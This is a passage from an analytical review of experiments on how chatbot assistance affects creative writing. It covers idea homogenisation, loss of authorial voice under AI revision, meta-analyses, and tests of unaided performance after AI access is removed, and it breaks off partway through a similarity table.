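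### Better lists, less enjoyment

Mei, Brewis and colleagues (2025), in *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?*, measured how students felt about writing as well as what they wrote. The 225 students, all at UK universities, had ten minutes to write about 100 words naming as many unique uses as possible for a printer in the year 2097 that can print anything. Mei and colleagues call this task creative writing, but the students did not write stories. The researchers told a randomly chosen group to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

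The researchers scored creativity by counting the uses each student proposed and the categories those uses fell into. A student who proposed printing houses, villages and buildings earned three points for the number of uses and one for variety, because all three are constructions. GPT-4o did the counting, and on a sample of 40 answers it agreed well with three human raters. The writing checker Grammarly counted the errors and unclear passages.

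Overall, the students with ChatGPT did better on every measure and finished sooner. Non-native English speakers gained the most. Native speakers who had used ChatGPT before wrote faster with it, but their writing was not clearly better.

Students who said they had relied entirely on ChatGPT, about 27% of the group that used it, scored highest. Those who edited its output came next, followed by those who went back and forth with it, and students who worked without it scored lowest. Students chose how to use ChatGPT, so this ranking doesn't prove that contributing more makes the result worse. But it suggests that the scores mostly reflected ChatGPT's strong ability to make lists.

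Mei and colleagues also counted each group's combined ideas. The ChatGPT group scored higher on both counts, and the researchers conclude that AI may support a diversity of ideas. That conclusion doesn't follow from a total. Suppose 100 students list three uses each, and 200 of the 300 are different. With ChatGPT they list six each, and 300 of the 600 are different. The group has more distinct ideas, but the share of repeats has risen from a third to a half, and any two students' lists will probably overlap more. In a longer piece of writing, where each person needs only one plot, the overlap matters more than the total.

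The results on enjoyment are more relevant to people's future as writers. Students rated the value, enjoyment, difficulty and effort of creative writing from 1 to 5 before and after the task. Those who used ChatGPT said the task was easier, but their ratings of enjoyment and value fell overall. Ratings hardly changed among students who wrote without it. Enjoyment and value ratings did not fall among native speakers who had previous experience with ChatGPT, and in two of the other three groups some of the declines were too small to distinguish from chance.

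The first ratings were about a typical creative writing task and the second were about this one, so some of the change might reflect the odd subject, but that would have affected the students without ChatGPT too. It is less clear how long the loss of enjoyment lasts, because Mei and colleagues saw each student only once, for a ten-minute task. They call for longer studies. People who enjoy writing less may practise less, which could make their unaided writing worse.

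### Handing over the plan, the draft or both

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment the AI supplied a plot and nothing else. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, varied how much of the work people gave up. Their 285 students wrote two stories of 1,000 words in sessions of 105 minutes. On the first day everyone wrote alone. On the second day everyone used ChatGPT 3.5, and Hosanagar and Ahn randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working:

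- In the "Human Confirmation" group, ChatGPT supplied the idea, the outline, the draft and the edits. Students could accept or reject its output but had instructions not to add ideas of their own.
- In the "Human Creativity" group, students thought of the idea and wrote the outline without AI. ChatGPT then drafted and edited the story.
- In the "Copilot" group, students and ChatGPT worked together at every stage.

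*PNAS Nexus* published the experiment in November 2026, but a preprint, *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), appeared almost two years earlier, and the model was already old then. The results on quality may differ with a current chatbot.

Four people rated each story from 1 to 7, two of them classmates and two recruited from outside the class. Hosanagar and Ahn compared how much students' ratings changed from the first day to the second in each group. The change in overall quality was 0.43 points lower in the Human Confirmation group than in the Copilot group and 0.27 points lower than in the Human Creativity group, though the second gap could be chance. Readers found the stories that ChatGPT planned and wrote less interesting (4.72) than the ones the same students had written alone (4.96). Ratings did not fall in this way in the other two groups.

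Students spent 36.2% less time on the second story than on the first, and the saving was about the same in all three groups, including the one that gave everything to ChatGPT.

Stronger writers lost the most from a passive role. Students who had written well on the first day did worse in the Human Confirmation group than in the other two. Across all the students, those with higher scores on the word test wrote better stories on the first day but not on the second. Doshi and Hauser found almost the same thing with eight-sentence stories.

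Hosanagar and Ahn also report that weaker writers improved most between the two days, but this finding is less convincing. Some students wrote a poor first story because they had a bad day or an unlucky idea, and they would tend to do better the second time with or without ChatGPT. Nobody wrote the second story without AI, so we can't separate this effect from ChatGPT's.

The students' accounts help explain the ratings. In the Human Confirmation group, one student felt "super removed from the content of the story". Students' ratings of how far the process let them achieve what they wanted fell from 5.10 to 4.31 in that group and did not fall as much in the others, although the direct comparison between groups was not statistically clear. Students who had planned their own stories were more satisfied, but one of them said of ChatGPT's draft that "it just didn't have my voice". Controlling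 the plot evidently does not protect a writer's style if the chatbot writes the sentences.

### More genres in each story, fewer differences between stories

Hosanagar and Ahn had GPT-4o assign each story to one or more of nine genres, then measured how alike the stories in each group were, in genre and in overall meaning. The table shows the averages, and a higher number means the stories were more alike.

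| Who did the work | Genres per story | Genre similarity | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone (first day) | 3.45 | 0.532 | 0.647 |
| Student planned, ChatGPT wrote | 3.55 | 0.533 | 0.710 |
| Student and ChatGPT shared every stage | 3.76 | 0.527 | 0.743 |
| ChatGPT planned and wrote | 4.07 | 0.592 | 0.779 |

The more creative work ChatGPT did, the more genres each story combined. Fantasy, crime and science fiction became more common, while young adult fiction and stories from personal experience became rarer. A teacher might find one of these stories more adventurous than the student's earlier work, but thirty stories with a similar mixture would seem repetitive.

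Stories with more genres overlap more by chance, so the genre similarity scores need some caution. If two stories each have three of the nine genres at random, they share one on average, and their similarity is about 0.33. With four each, they share about 1.8, and their similarity is about 0.44. So some, and perhaps most, of the rise from 0.532 to 0.592 may come from the longer lists of genres.

The scores for meaning don't have this problem and are the stronger evidence. When ChatGPT did everything, similarity was 0.132 higher than on the first day. When students supplied the idea and the outline, it was still 0.063 higher, nearly half as much. This suggests that planning one's own story prevents part of the convergence and ChatGPT's drafting produces the rest. But the comparison with the first day is weaker than the comparison between the three groups, because everyone wrote without AI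 first and with it second. Familiarity with the exercise could also have made the second stories more alike.

An experiment on metaphors also compared help with ideas and help with wording. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors alone, from AI-generated ideas, or with an AI refining their own ideas. AI ideas generally raised the ratings of individual metaphors but made the collection less diverse. AI refinement did not reduce diversity.

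Non-native speakers contributed more diversity than native speakers, especially when they thought of ideas in their native language, but this advantage was no longer detectable when people worked from AI ideas. A similarity score for a whole class would not show this loss because it does not identify which writers' differences have disappeared.

Metaphors stayed diverse when AI refined them, but Hosanagar and Ahn found some convergence in stories even when students had done the planning. The difference in length may explain this. A polished metaphor is still almost entirely the writer's idea, whereas drafting 1,000 words from an outline involves hundreds of choices about scenes, dialogue and description, and ChatGPT made most of them.

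### Free use of a newer model

The strict rules in these experiments help isolate which part of the help matters, but they don't resemble ordinary use. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, gave people more freedom and a newer model, GPT-5 mini. Two hundred people planned a story of 250 to 350 words without AI for up to five minutes, then had up to 20 minutes to write it. A random half had to use the assistant at least once while writing, but could otherwise use it as much as they liked.

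Of the people with the assistant, 91% asked for at least one complete draft, even though they had just made their own plans. The assistant saved little time, as people wrote for 18.6 minutes on average with it and 20.6 without it.

GPT-5 mini's drafts were very similar to one another, and many opened with the narrator waking up. People rarely submitted them unchanged. They edited the text and asked for new versions with more specific instructions, and the final stories were much closer in variety to those written without AI. On most of the embedding measures, though, the assisted stories were still more alike than the unassisted ones.

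Because of this recovery, a study that measures raw chatbot output, or forbids people to change it, will overstate how alike people's stories become in practice. Jo and Raghavan also tested paying people a bonus for originality. In a second study with 400 people, the bonus made product pitches more varied. The result for stories pointed the same way but could have been due to chance.

Even the participants with the most freedom had at most 25 minutes, including the extra time Jo and Raghavan allowed for fixing the length. A novelist who spends a year revising has far more time to move away from a chatbot's first draft. But many students write assignments in a hurry and have no bonus to win, so they may edit less than these participants did.

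### Combining the studies

Two meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, cover much of this research. De Rooij and Biskjaer focus on whether people's work becomes more alike, and Holzner and colleagues also examine whether it becomes more creative. Both express results in standard deviations so that they can combine studies that used different scales. Holzner and colleagues use Hedges' g, which is the effect size d corrected for small samples.

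| Comparison of people with and without AI help | Studies | Effect sizes | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity, all tasks (Holzner and colleagues) | 12 | 21 | 0.27 higher |
| Creativity, creative writing only (Holzner and colleagues) | 4 | 7 | 0.05 higher, unclear |
| Diversity (Holzner and colleagues) | 4 | 6 | 0.86 lower |
| Similarity (de Rooij and Biskjaer) | 19 | 61 | 0.33 higher |

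The gain in creativity is small and somewhat fragile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.53, and removing any one of certain studies makes it include zero. For creative writing, the estimate is close to zero, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.51, which is compatible with moderate harm or moderate benefit. That estimate rests on seven comparisons, including the printer exercise by Mei and colleagues. The improvement that Doshi and Hauser found has therefore not yet been shown to hold for stories in general.

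Holzner and colleagues found larger gains for members of the public (0.65) than for academic or business participants, whose average gains were around zero. Gains were also larger with GPT-3.5 (0.59) than with GPT-4 (0.09), even though GPT-4 is the stronger model. These patterns are hard to separate because one paper, by Lee and Chung, supplied six of the 21 comparisons, and it tested members of the public with GPT-3.5 on listing ideas. The older model's apparent advantage may just reflect the people and tasks in that paper.

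The estimated 0.86 fall in diversity is based on only six comparisons. Leaving out one extreme result reduces the estimate to 0.66. Another of the six comes from a study by Ismayilzada and colleagues, who compared stories by people with stories by 60 language models. Their study tested what models write alone, so it shouldn't count towards an estimate of what people write with help. Doshi and Hauser's is the only experiment on assisted stories included in the estimate.

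De Rooij and Biskjaer's estimate is the better guide to homogenisation because it draws on more studies and a later search. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen assisted text would be more typical of its group than a randomly chosen unassisted one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The estimate changed little when de Rooij and Biskjaer varied the analysis, and they found no sign that it came from researchers publishing only positive results.

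Convergence was strongest in the constrained idea tasks. Dolan reports no strong evidence of differences among the other three types (open-ended divergent thinking, writing and visual art). The average of 0.33 includes the constrained tasks, so the effect for stories alone may be smaller.

An effect of this size would be hard to notice in one classroom, but a publisher or competition judge who reads thousands of submissions might well see it. The effect is also an average across people who used AI in very different ways. In Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment, students who planned their own stories and students who left everything to ChatGPT both had AI help, but one group's stories were considerably more alike than the other's.

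Neither meta-analysis can settle whether chatbots erode skill. Holzner and colleagues point out that each study they collected took place at a single point in time. A few of the studies in de Rooij and Biskjaer's review gave people new tasks once they no longer had the AI, and their ideas tended to stay more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat this result as tentative, and it is evidence about homogenisation rather than skill.

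Hosanagar and Ahn came closest to testing erosion, because they had every student write a story alone before using ChatGPT. To test it, they would also have needed a third story written without help, and a group that wrote all three alone.

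## Why do texts written with AI help become alike?

Chatbots seem to make people's texts more alike in three ways. Different companies' models give similar answers to the same request, writers stay close to the idea a chatbot shows them, and AI revision shifts the wording of everyone's drafts in much the same direction. A writer can avoid one of these effects but not the others. For example, if someone invents a plot alone and then has a chatbot polish the sentences, the wording still shifts.

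### Models resemble one another

In a study covered by KQED's *The AI ‘Hivemind’*, more than 70 LLMs gave similar answers to brainstorming and creative writing prompts. The article also reports that Bruce Maxwell, a professor of computer science at Northeastern University, kept seeing the same phrases, word choices and even commas while grading exams for an online course.

The same thing happens in fiction, even when a single model starts afresh each time. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave GPT-4 Turbo a prompt about an AI that becomes conscious. In two separate runs, it wrote about a researcher who treats the AI as compensation for losing a daughter. Given the same prompt, one group of people wrote about an AI's happy awakening and another about scientists who fear it. Li and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate a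 pattern that also appears in their similarity scores.

Admissions essays allow a more exact comparison. Moon, Green and Kushlev analysed 2,200 of them in *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*. According to Apeejay News' *AI essays less diverse than student writing*, people who applied to university between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT, wrote the human essays, and GPT-4 answered the same prompts. The researchers measured the "diversity growth rate", which is how much new meaning each additional essay adds to a collection.

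An early analysis of 600 essays shows how this works. Moon, Kronthal and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Generated Content Achieves More Divergence than LLM-Generated Content*, used 200 essays by randomly chosen applicants, 200 by applicants drawn about equally from six racial and ethnic groups, and 200 by GPT-4. They scored each essay by how far apart in meaning its words were. A single GPT-4 essay scored only slightly lower than a single human one (826.9 against 829.9 for the random applicants, on a scale where 1,000 is a distance of 1). They then drew random sets of 2 to 34 essays and scored each set as a whole. The gain over a single essay roughly followed this formula, where n is the number of essays in the set:

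gain = a + b × ln(n)

| Essays by | a | b | Gain with 2 essays | Gain with 34 essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random applicants | 3.00 | 0.59 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Applicants from six groups | 3.47 | 0.77 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Adding 32 essays to a pair added about 1.7 points of new meaning when random applicants wrote them and 0.1 points when GPT-4 did. The point scale is arbitrary, so only the comparison matters. Someone who read only one essay of each kind would hardly notice a difference. In the full study, the gap also grew as Moon and colleagues added more essays, and it persisted when they changed GPT-4's prompts and settings to get more variety.

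These applicants were writing about their own lives, but GPT-4 had no personal experience to draw on. A student who told it about her childhood would get a less generic essay. The study therefore helps explain why assisted essays become alike, but it does not estimate how alike they are.

Patel and colleagues examined whether models are becoming more varied as they improve. They gave the same prompts to 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Ten prompts asked for unusual uses of an object, and 100 were open-ended requests from real users. For each period, they measured the distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the answers of different companies' models.

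The models became more alike. On the object prompts, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the real requests, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues recalculated the trend 1,000 times, choosing different models to represent each company, and found a decline every time.

The large fall on the object prompts is hard to interpret because Patel and colleagues compared whole lists of uses without controlling for length, so it may partly reflect longer lists from newer models. The fall was small on the real requests, which are closer to what writers ask for. So sameness is not decreasing as models improve, and it may be increasing.

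The distance between models cannot show that they are becoming less creative, as Patel and colleagues suggest. Each model could be getting better at finding good ideas while all of them converge on the same ones. Other tests distinguish how creative models are from how similar they are. In an experiment by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, described by Dolan, 22 chatbots and 102 people took verbal creativity tests. PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* reports that individual models did as well as the average person or slightly better on most of the tests, although their answers were strikingly alike. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* reports that larger models produce more original associations, but that each increase in size helps less.

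Part of the explanation may be the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) compared essays people wrote with GPT-3 and with InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. InstructGPT's suggestions were more alike, and so were the essays people wrote with it. Essays written with GPT-3 did not show a clear loss of diversity. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* describes another study, in which training models to follow instructions made their vocabulary more varied but their sentence structures and meanings less varied.

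Both comparisons are between versions of the same model, so they don't explain why rival companies' models resemble one another. Patel and colleagues mention overlapping training data, common training techniques and distillation (training one model on another's output) as possible causes, but they could not measure how much each contributes.

### Writers build on the idea they are shown

Models make similar suggestions, and this makes texts more alike because people tend to stay close to those suggestions, as the writers in Doshi and Hauser's study did.

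*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models* (2024) found that people who used ChatGPT had more similar ideas than people who used a different creativity tool. So the similarity does not come only from having a starting point, such as a prompt from a book of writing exercises. The ChatGPT users also had more ideas, in more detail, but felt less responsible for them. Detailed suggestions may leave writers less to invent than vague ones do, but the study did not test this.

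Li and colleagues' experiment shows more clearly how much a plan constrains the person who writes from it. Each story passed through six stages: plan, write, review, revise, review again and revise again. At each stage, a person or GPT-4 Turbo saw the writing prompt and the previous stage's output. Li and colleagues scored a story's diversity as 1 minus its average similarity to the other stories on the same prompt, so higher scores mean more varied stories.

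First drafts had an average diversity of more than 0.5 when people wrote from another person's plan, but only about 0.35 when they wrote from GPT-4 Turbo's. The instructions were the same and AI had not yet written or edited any of the text, so the difference probably comes from the plans. People did not copy the plans closely, since their drafts were still far more varied than GPT-4 Turbo's own, which scored about 0.17. They made major changes to the plot, but most of them started from similar plans.

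### AI revision moves wording towards one norm

A writer who brings a finished draft to a chatbot has already chosen the idea, so anchoring should matter less, but the wording can still converge. All three models in *Voice Under Revision* changed 13 markers of style in the same direction. That would not by itself make the texts more alike, but the study also measured how far apart the texts were.

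The study used 300 true first-person stories, averaging 244 words, from sources such as Reddit posts and oral histories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each story under three prompts: to improve it, to improve it while preserving the author's voice, and simply to rewrite it.

When models were asked to improve a story, the average number of commas rose from 8 to about 13, and the share of texts with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Contractions fell by 31% and words such as "I" and "my" by 9%. Leaving the word "improve" out of the request made almost no difference, so the models were not simply responding to a hint that the story was bad.

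Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced the differences between texts on 45 of 58 measures of style, and the texts' average distance from the centre of the group fell by 9%. The models can move texts towards a similar style from opposite directions. Contractions, for example, became rarer in transcripts of speech and slightly more common in recollections that were already formal.

A computer program then tried to match each rewritten story to its original among all 300, using only style. It succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. Texts this short contain little evidence of style, so even a light human edit might make the program fail. But all three models started from the same stories, so the texts' length can't explain the gap between them. How much of a writer's style remains evidently depends a good deal on the chatbot.

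The models also turned narrators in the middle of events into people reflecting on them afterwards. Phrases such as "looking back" became more common, while action verbs and words such as "because" became rarer. In one story about a breakup, the writer's "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying".

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced their changes by about a third on average. It limited what they added more than what they removed. They added far fewer emotional words and longer words, but cut first-person words almost as much as before. Sometimes the request backfired. One writer described messaging a stranger who seemed upset, and explained simply that they liked to keep everyone happy. Claude, asked to preserve the writer's voice, added "Something inside me shifted" and a good deal of introspection that the writer had not expressed.

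*Voice Under Revision* did not involve readers, so it is unclear which of these changes people would notice. It also left the writers out of the revision process, whereas real users can reject a revision or restore their own words.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the US to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. They then divided those 55 by how much of the text the model had generated, counting 27 as heavy users and 28 as light users. The light users included 12 who refused to have the model generate any of their essay.

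Compared with people who had no AI, heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. They also reported struggling about as much, so relief at an easier task does not obviously explain their satisfaction. Light users' ratings were similar to those of people without AI.

The heavy users' essays were also more alike in meaning, forming a tight cluster on a map of the embeddings. The share of them that took no side on the question was 68.9% higher than among essays written without AI. Light users' essays were spread out much like the unassisted ones.

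The study randomly assigned people to AI or no AI, but those with AI chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no strong view about money and happiness might both let the chatbot write and end up with a neutral essay. So comparing heavy users with the group without AI can't show that heavy use caused the differences. Comparing all 55 people in one group with all 45 in the other could show the effect of access, but the main results are for the subgroups.

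A second part of the study avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. They gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes, nearly all in the same direction, even when the prompt asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections. When the models made general revisions, they cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, while the students changed the frequency of each type of word by less than 5%.

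Some of these edits changed the argument. One student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready.

*Voice Under Revision* reports that rewriting left meaning mostly intact, with average embedding similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 between originals and rewrites. Some rewrites could still have reversed individual claims, because an embedding of a whole text mainly captures its subject and can hardly register a reversed claim in one sentence. Abdulhai and colleagues used maps of embeddings to show that essays converged. Flattening an embedding of hundreds of numbers into two dimensions distorts distances, so the maps are better evidence that the essays moved in the same direction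 than of how close together they ended up.

Models push people's writing towards a norm that is closer to some groups' writing than to others'. Neuroscience News' *AI Admissions Essays Align with Privileged Male Writing Patterns* describes a comparison of more than 150,000 human admissions essays with more than 25,000 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The AI essays were less varied and most resembled those of male applicants from privileged backgrounds. Revising towards this style would change some people's writing much more than others'.

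### What weakens the effect

The simplest remedy is to ask the chatbot for something more unusual, but the voice-preserving prompts removed only a third of the stylistic change, and altered prompts did not close the gap between GPT-4's essays and people's. AI companies could also change how they train their models. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) lists several training methods meant to restore variety, but cautions that the added variety may be superficial because human variety comes from differences in culture and experience.

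Another option is to consult more than one assistant. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had people write an argumentative essay and a creative one, with five minutes for each. Some had no AI, some had one assistant (either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6), and others had both models in different roles. For the creative essay, one model commented on imagination and voice and the other on craft and structure. The assistants gave feedback in messages of at most 50 words and did not write the essays.

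Kumar and colleagues recruited 419 people, of whom 247 produced two usable essays. They had a model extract the main ideas from each essay and measured how similar the ideas were across writers. Average similarity was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Quality scores, out of 5, rose by 0.33 points with one assistant and 0.23 with two.

This is encouraging but far from conclusive. One assistant made ideas only 0.013 more alike, and the difference between one assistant and two could be due to chance (p = 0.065). The people with two assistants had both a second model and specialised roles, so the experiment can't show which helped. More of them also felt overwhelmed or confused, and one found it distracting to get suggestions from both sides.

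Restricting access might also help, although the evidence is thin. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 24 college students to write an essay with no chatbot, with at most three prompts and short replies, or with unlimited use. Essays in the unlimited group were more similar to the chatbot's replies than those in the restricted group (0.552 against 0.444), but with eight students per group this could easily be chance. The restricted chatbot was also told to give only general guidance, so its users had less text to borrow. The study compared essays with the chatbot's replies, not with one another, and students who got different replies could all copy heavily without their essays becoming alike.

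The restriction may have done more for students' sense of ownership. Five of the eight students with limited access would have submitted the essay as their own independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. The other six were unsure.

The strongest evidence is about the stage at which a person contributes. Li and colleagues gave each person one role in writing a story, left the rest to GPT-4 Turbo, and compared the results with stories written by people alone and by the model alone.

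| Who did the work | Average diversity |
|---|---|
| People did everything | 0.53 |
| People revised, AI did the rest | 0.40 |
| A person planned, AI did the rest | 0.36 |
| A person wrote the draft, AI did the rest | 0.28 |
| People reviewed, AI did the rest | 0.21 |
| AI did everything | 0.19 |

Having a person write the plan recovered about half of the diversity lost when GPT-4 Turbo did everything. Hosanagar and Ahn's students likewise avoided roughly half of the convergence when they planned their own stories and let ChatGPT draft them. Having a person write the draft recovered only about a quarter, even though drafting is more work than planning. The first drafts in these two conditions were about equally varied, but the model's later revisions removed more of the variety when a person had written the draft than when a person had written the plan.

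The way GPT-4 Turbo revised stories helps to explain why they became alike. Li and colleagues had another LLM label the changes at each stage, and 44% of GPT-4 Turbo's were paraphrases. That model tended to keep a story's events and replace its wording, while people more often dropped or transformed events. In one case, a person's draft about a young man asleep on a bench had strayed from the prompt. The next person turned the scene into an AI's first moments of consciousness, and readers rated the new version much more creative.

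Reviewing added almost nothing, because the reviewers could only comment and the model mostly did not follow their advice. Checking a chatbot's draft and asking for improvements may therefore not be enough to keep the work a writer's own.

Stories revised by people had the best diversity score, but the comparison is slightly unfair because two people revised each of those stories and only one person planned each of the others. The revised stories also had the lowest average creativity rating of the four mixed arrangements, at 4.54 out of 7. Stories written entirely by AI averaged 5.10, and stories written entirely by people averaged 4.35. With about 24 stories in each arrangement, the differences between the four mixed arrangements could be due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo was also old by 2026, and a newer model might follow a reviewer's advice more faithfully.

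### Could the similarity be harmless?

If AI help makes stories better, their similarity doesn't matter to someone who reads only one, since they never see the others. It does matter to people who read many, such as editors and teachers, and to readers who want something they have not read before. Doshi and Hauser describe this as a social dilemma.

The gain in quality is also less certain than the reply suggests. Holzner and colleagues' pooled estimate for creative writing was close to zero. Li and colleagues' raters were not experts, and in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment the public liked AI passages that trained writers rejected. In the two-assistant experiment, GPT-5.2 was one of the assistants and also scored the essays. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of human raters on a sample, but they could still overstate the benefit if it favoured essays shaped by its own kind of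 advice.

Whether similarity does harm also depends on what the text is for. Instructions for assembling a bookcase don't need to be distinctive, but an admissions essay is supposed to tell an admissions officer something that the grades do not. If every applicant's essay improves by the same amount and tells a similar story of growth through adversity, no applicant gains an advantage and the officer learns less about each of them. Fiction is more like the essay, because a reader who has just finished one story about a dead grandmother's letters has less reason to start another.

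Similarity may be harmless when the person's own contribution is distinct, and there is some evidence for this. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, the sentences that people wrote themselves while using InstructGPT were as varied as those of people writing alone, and the sameness came from the model's sentences. In a study by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who used AI lightly wrote essays much like the unassisted ones. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, describes experiments in which AI either revised students' old admissions essays or wrote new ones. In both cases the words became more varied and the ideas less so, but the revised essays stayed more distinct.

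In each case, though, the writing stayed distinct only in part or only where the AI had done little. In Li and colleagues' study, stories based on human plans were more varied than the model's own, but much less varied than those people wrote without it. The student who argued against self-driving cars had a distinct opinion, but a grammar check garbled it. The reply is most convincing for a writer who chooses the plot and also makes the final decision on every sentence.

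We also can't count on writers to notice and correct the problem, because they can't see from their own story that it resembles other people's. Losing their own voice is easier to notice, and the heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' study did notice it, but they were satisfied anyway. They were paid to write about money and happiness, so they may not have minded sounding like someone else. People writing a story they care about might mind much more.

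## What happens when the chatbot is taken away?

To find out whether AI help changes what people can do alone, researchers have to take it away and test the same people again. Few have done this for creative work. In the two most informative studies, people thought of uses for objects, improved products or solved word puzzles, but they did not write stories. In both, people who had received ready-made AI output later did about as well without it as people who had never received any. There is some evidence that their ideas stayed more alike, but it is weaker than the headlines suggest.

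### Five days with ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues ran a seven-day experiment with 61 university students from 31 majors. Every day, each student had three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a pen, and unlimited time to propose new features for a company's product, such as virtual reality glasses. On days 1 and 7, everyone worked alone. On days 2 to 6, 31 randomly chosen students used ChatGPT with GPT-4, while the other 30 (the control group) continued to work alone. About a month later, all the students listed uses for a sponge without AI.

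The table gives average scores. For the object task, each student's novelty and usefulness scores are totals over all of their ideas. For the product task, two people with product development experience rated each proposal as a whole.

| Score | Group | Day 1 (everyone alone) | Average of days 2 to 6 | Day 7 (everyone alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object uses: novelty | Control | 7.50 | 21.86 | 13.02 |
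| | ChatGPT | 8.78 | 39.75 | 17.60 |
| Object uses: usefulness | Control | 29.92 | 24.06 | 27.27 |
| | ChatGPT | 34.35 | 42.70 | 26.73 |
| Object uses: different kinds of use | Control | 5.87 | 5.70 | 5.80 |
| | ChatGPT | 6.77 | 8.40 | 5.71 |
| Product: creativity | Control | 3.97 | 2.96 | 3.38 |
| | ChatGPT | 4.35 | 3.72 | 3.90 |
| Product: quality of writing | Control | 3.87 | 3.27 | 3.15 |
| | ChatGPT | 4.02 | 4.45 | 3.56 |

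While they had ChatGPT, students scored much higher than the control group on every measure in the table. On day 7, they fell back to about the control group's level, but they weren't clearly below it on any measure.

Students in the control group never used AI and listed about as many kinds of use on both days, but their average novelty score rose from 7.50 on day 1 to 30.77 on day 2. The object was different on day 2, and the raters may have applied the scale differently. A change in one group's score between the two days is therefore hard to interpret, and the fairest comparison is between the two groups on the same day.

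The ChatGPT group's average usefulness score fell by 7.6 points between day 1 and day 7, while the control group's fell by 2.7. This isn't clear evidence of erosion, because the ChatGPT group had started 4.4 points ahead. That gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22, meaning that gaps at least this large would arise about 22% of the time if the groups did not really differ), and a group that starts high by luck will tend to drop back. On the product task, ratings of writing quality fell less in the ChatGPT group (by 0.46) than in the control group (by 0.72).

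There is also no sign that the ChatGPT group missed out on learning. The control group had five more days of unaided practice and did no better at the end. But on the object task those five days amounted to 15 minutes of practice, which may be too little to teach anyone much.

Two of the scores matter most for writers. The first is the quality of writing in the product proposals, which raters judged on wording, structure and logic. This was the closest the experiment came to testing unaided writing, and on day 7 the ChatGPT group scored slightly higher (3.56 against 3.15), though the difference could be chance. The second is how well students recognised their own most creative idea, a kind of judgement that Gupta and Shabista predicted heavy AI users would lose. On day 7, the idea students chose scored on average 1.03 novelty points below their best one in the ChatGPT group and 0.97 below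 in the control group, which is practically the same.

The experiment had only about 30 students in each group, so its finding of "no difference" is imprecise. On day 7, the ChatGPT group's true average for usefulness could have been anywhere from about 8 points below the control group's to 7 points above it. The control group averaged 27, so the experiment cannot rule out a loss of more than a quarter on that measure.

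### Where the text and the tables disagree

Liu and colleagues write that the ChatGPT group's performance fell sharply on both tasks on day 7, and that no significant differences between the groups remained then or a month later. Their tables do not fully support this.

On the product task, the ChatGPT group's average creativity rating rose from 3.76 on day 6, with ChatGPT, to 3.90 on day 7, without it, although their writing quality fell. The product changed from day to day, so the rise probably means little. The tables also show the ChatGPT group doing significantly better on two measures after losing access. On day 7 raters found their product proposals more useful (p = 0.021), and a month later their sponge lists had higher novelty scores (p = 0.038).

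The former ChatGPT users probably scored higher for novelty on the sponge task because they thought of more uses, as their individual ideas were hardly more novel. Another table gives almost equal novelty scores of 2.56 for the ChatGPT group and 2.40 for the control group. These are probably averages per idea, whereas the significance test probably used totals. The ChatGPT group listed 5.39 kinds of use on average and the control group 4.27. Multiplying each group's score per idea by its number of kinds gives totals of 13.8 and 10.2, a gap of 3.6, which is close to the reported 3.69. The same calculation roughly reproduces the gap in usefulness.

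These results are weak evidence that ChatGPT helped in the long run. The tables report 11 comparisons between the groups after the AI was gone, and with that many, one or two p-values can easily fall below 0.05 by chance. But both significant differences favour the ChatGPT group, so the experiment is an odd basis for claims of lasting damage.

### Did their ideas stay more alike?

The experiment's more worrying finding is homogenisation. Liu and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar the students' answers were within each group. They conclude that the ChatGPT group's answers became more alike during the five days and stayed more alike afterwards.

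| Average similarity | Control | ChatGPT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object uses, day 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
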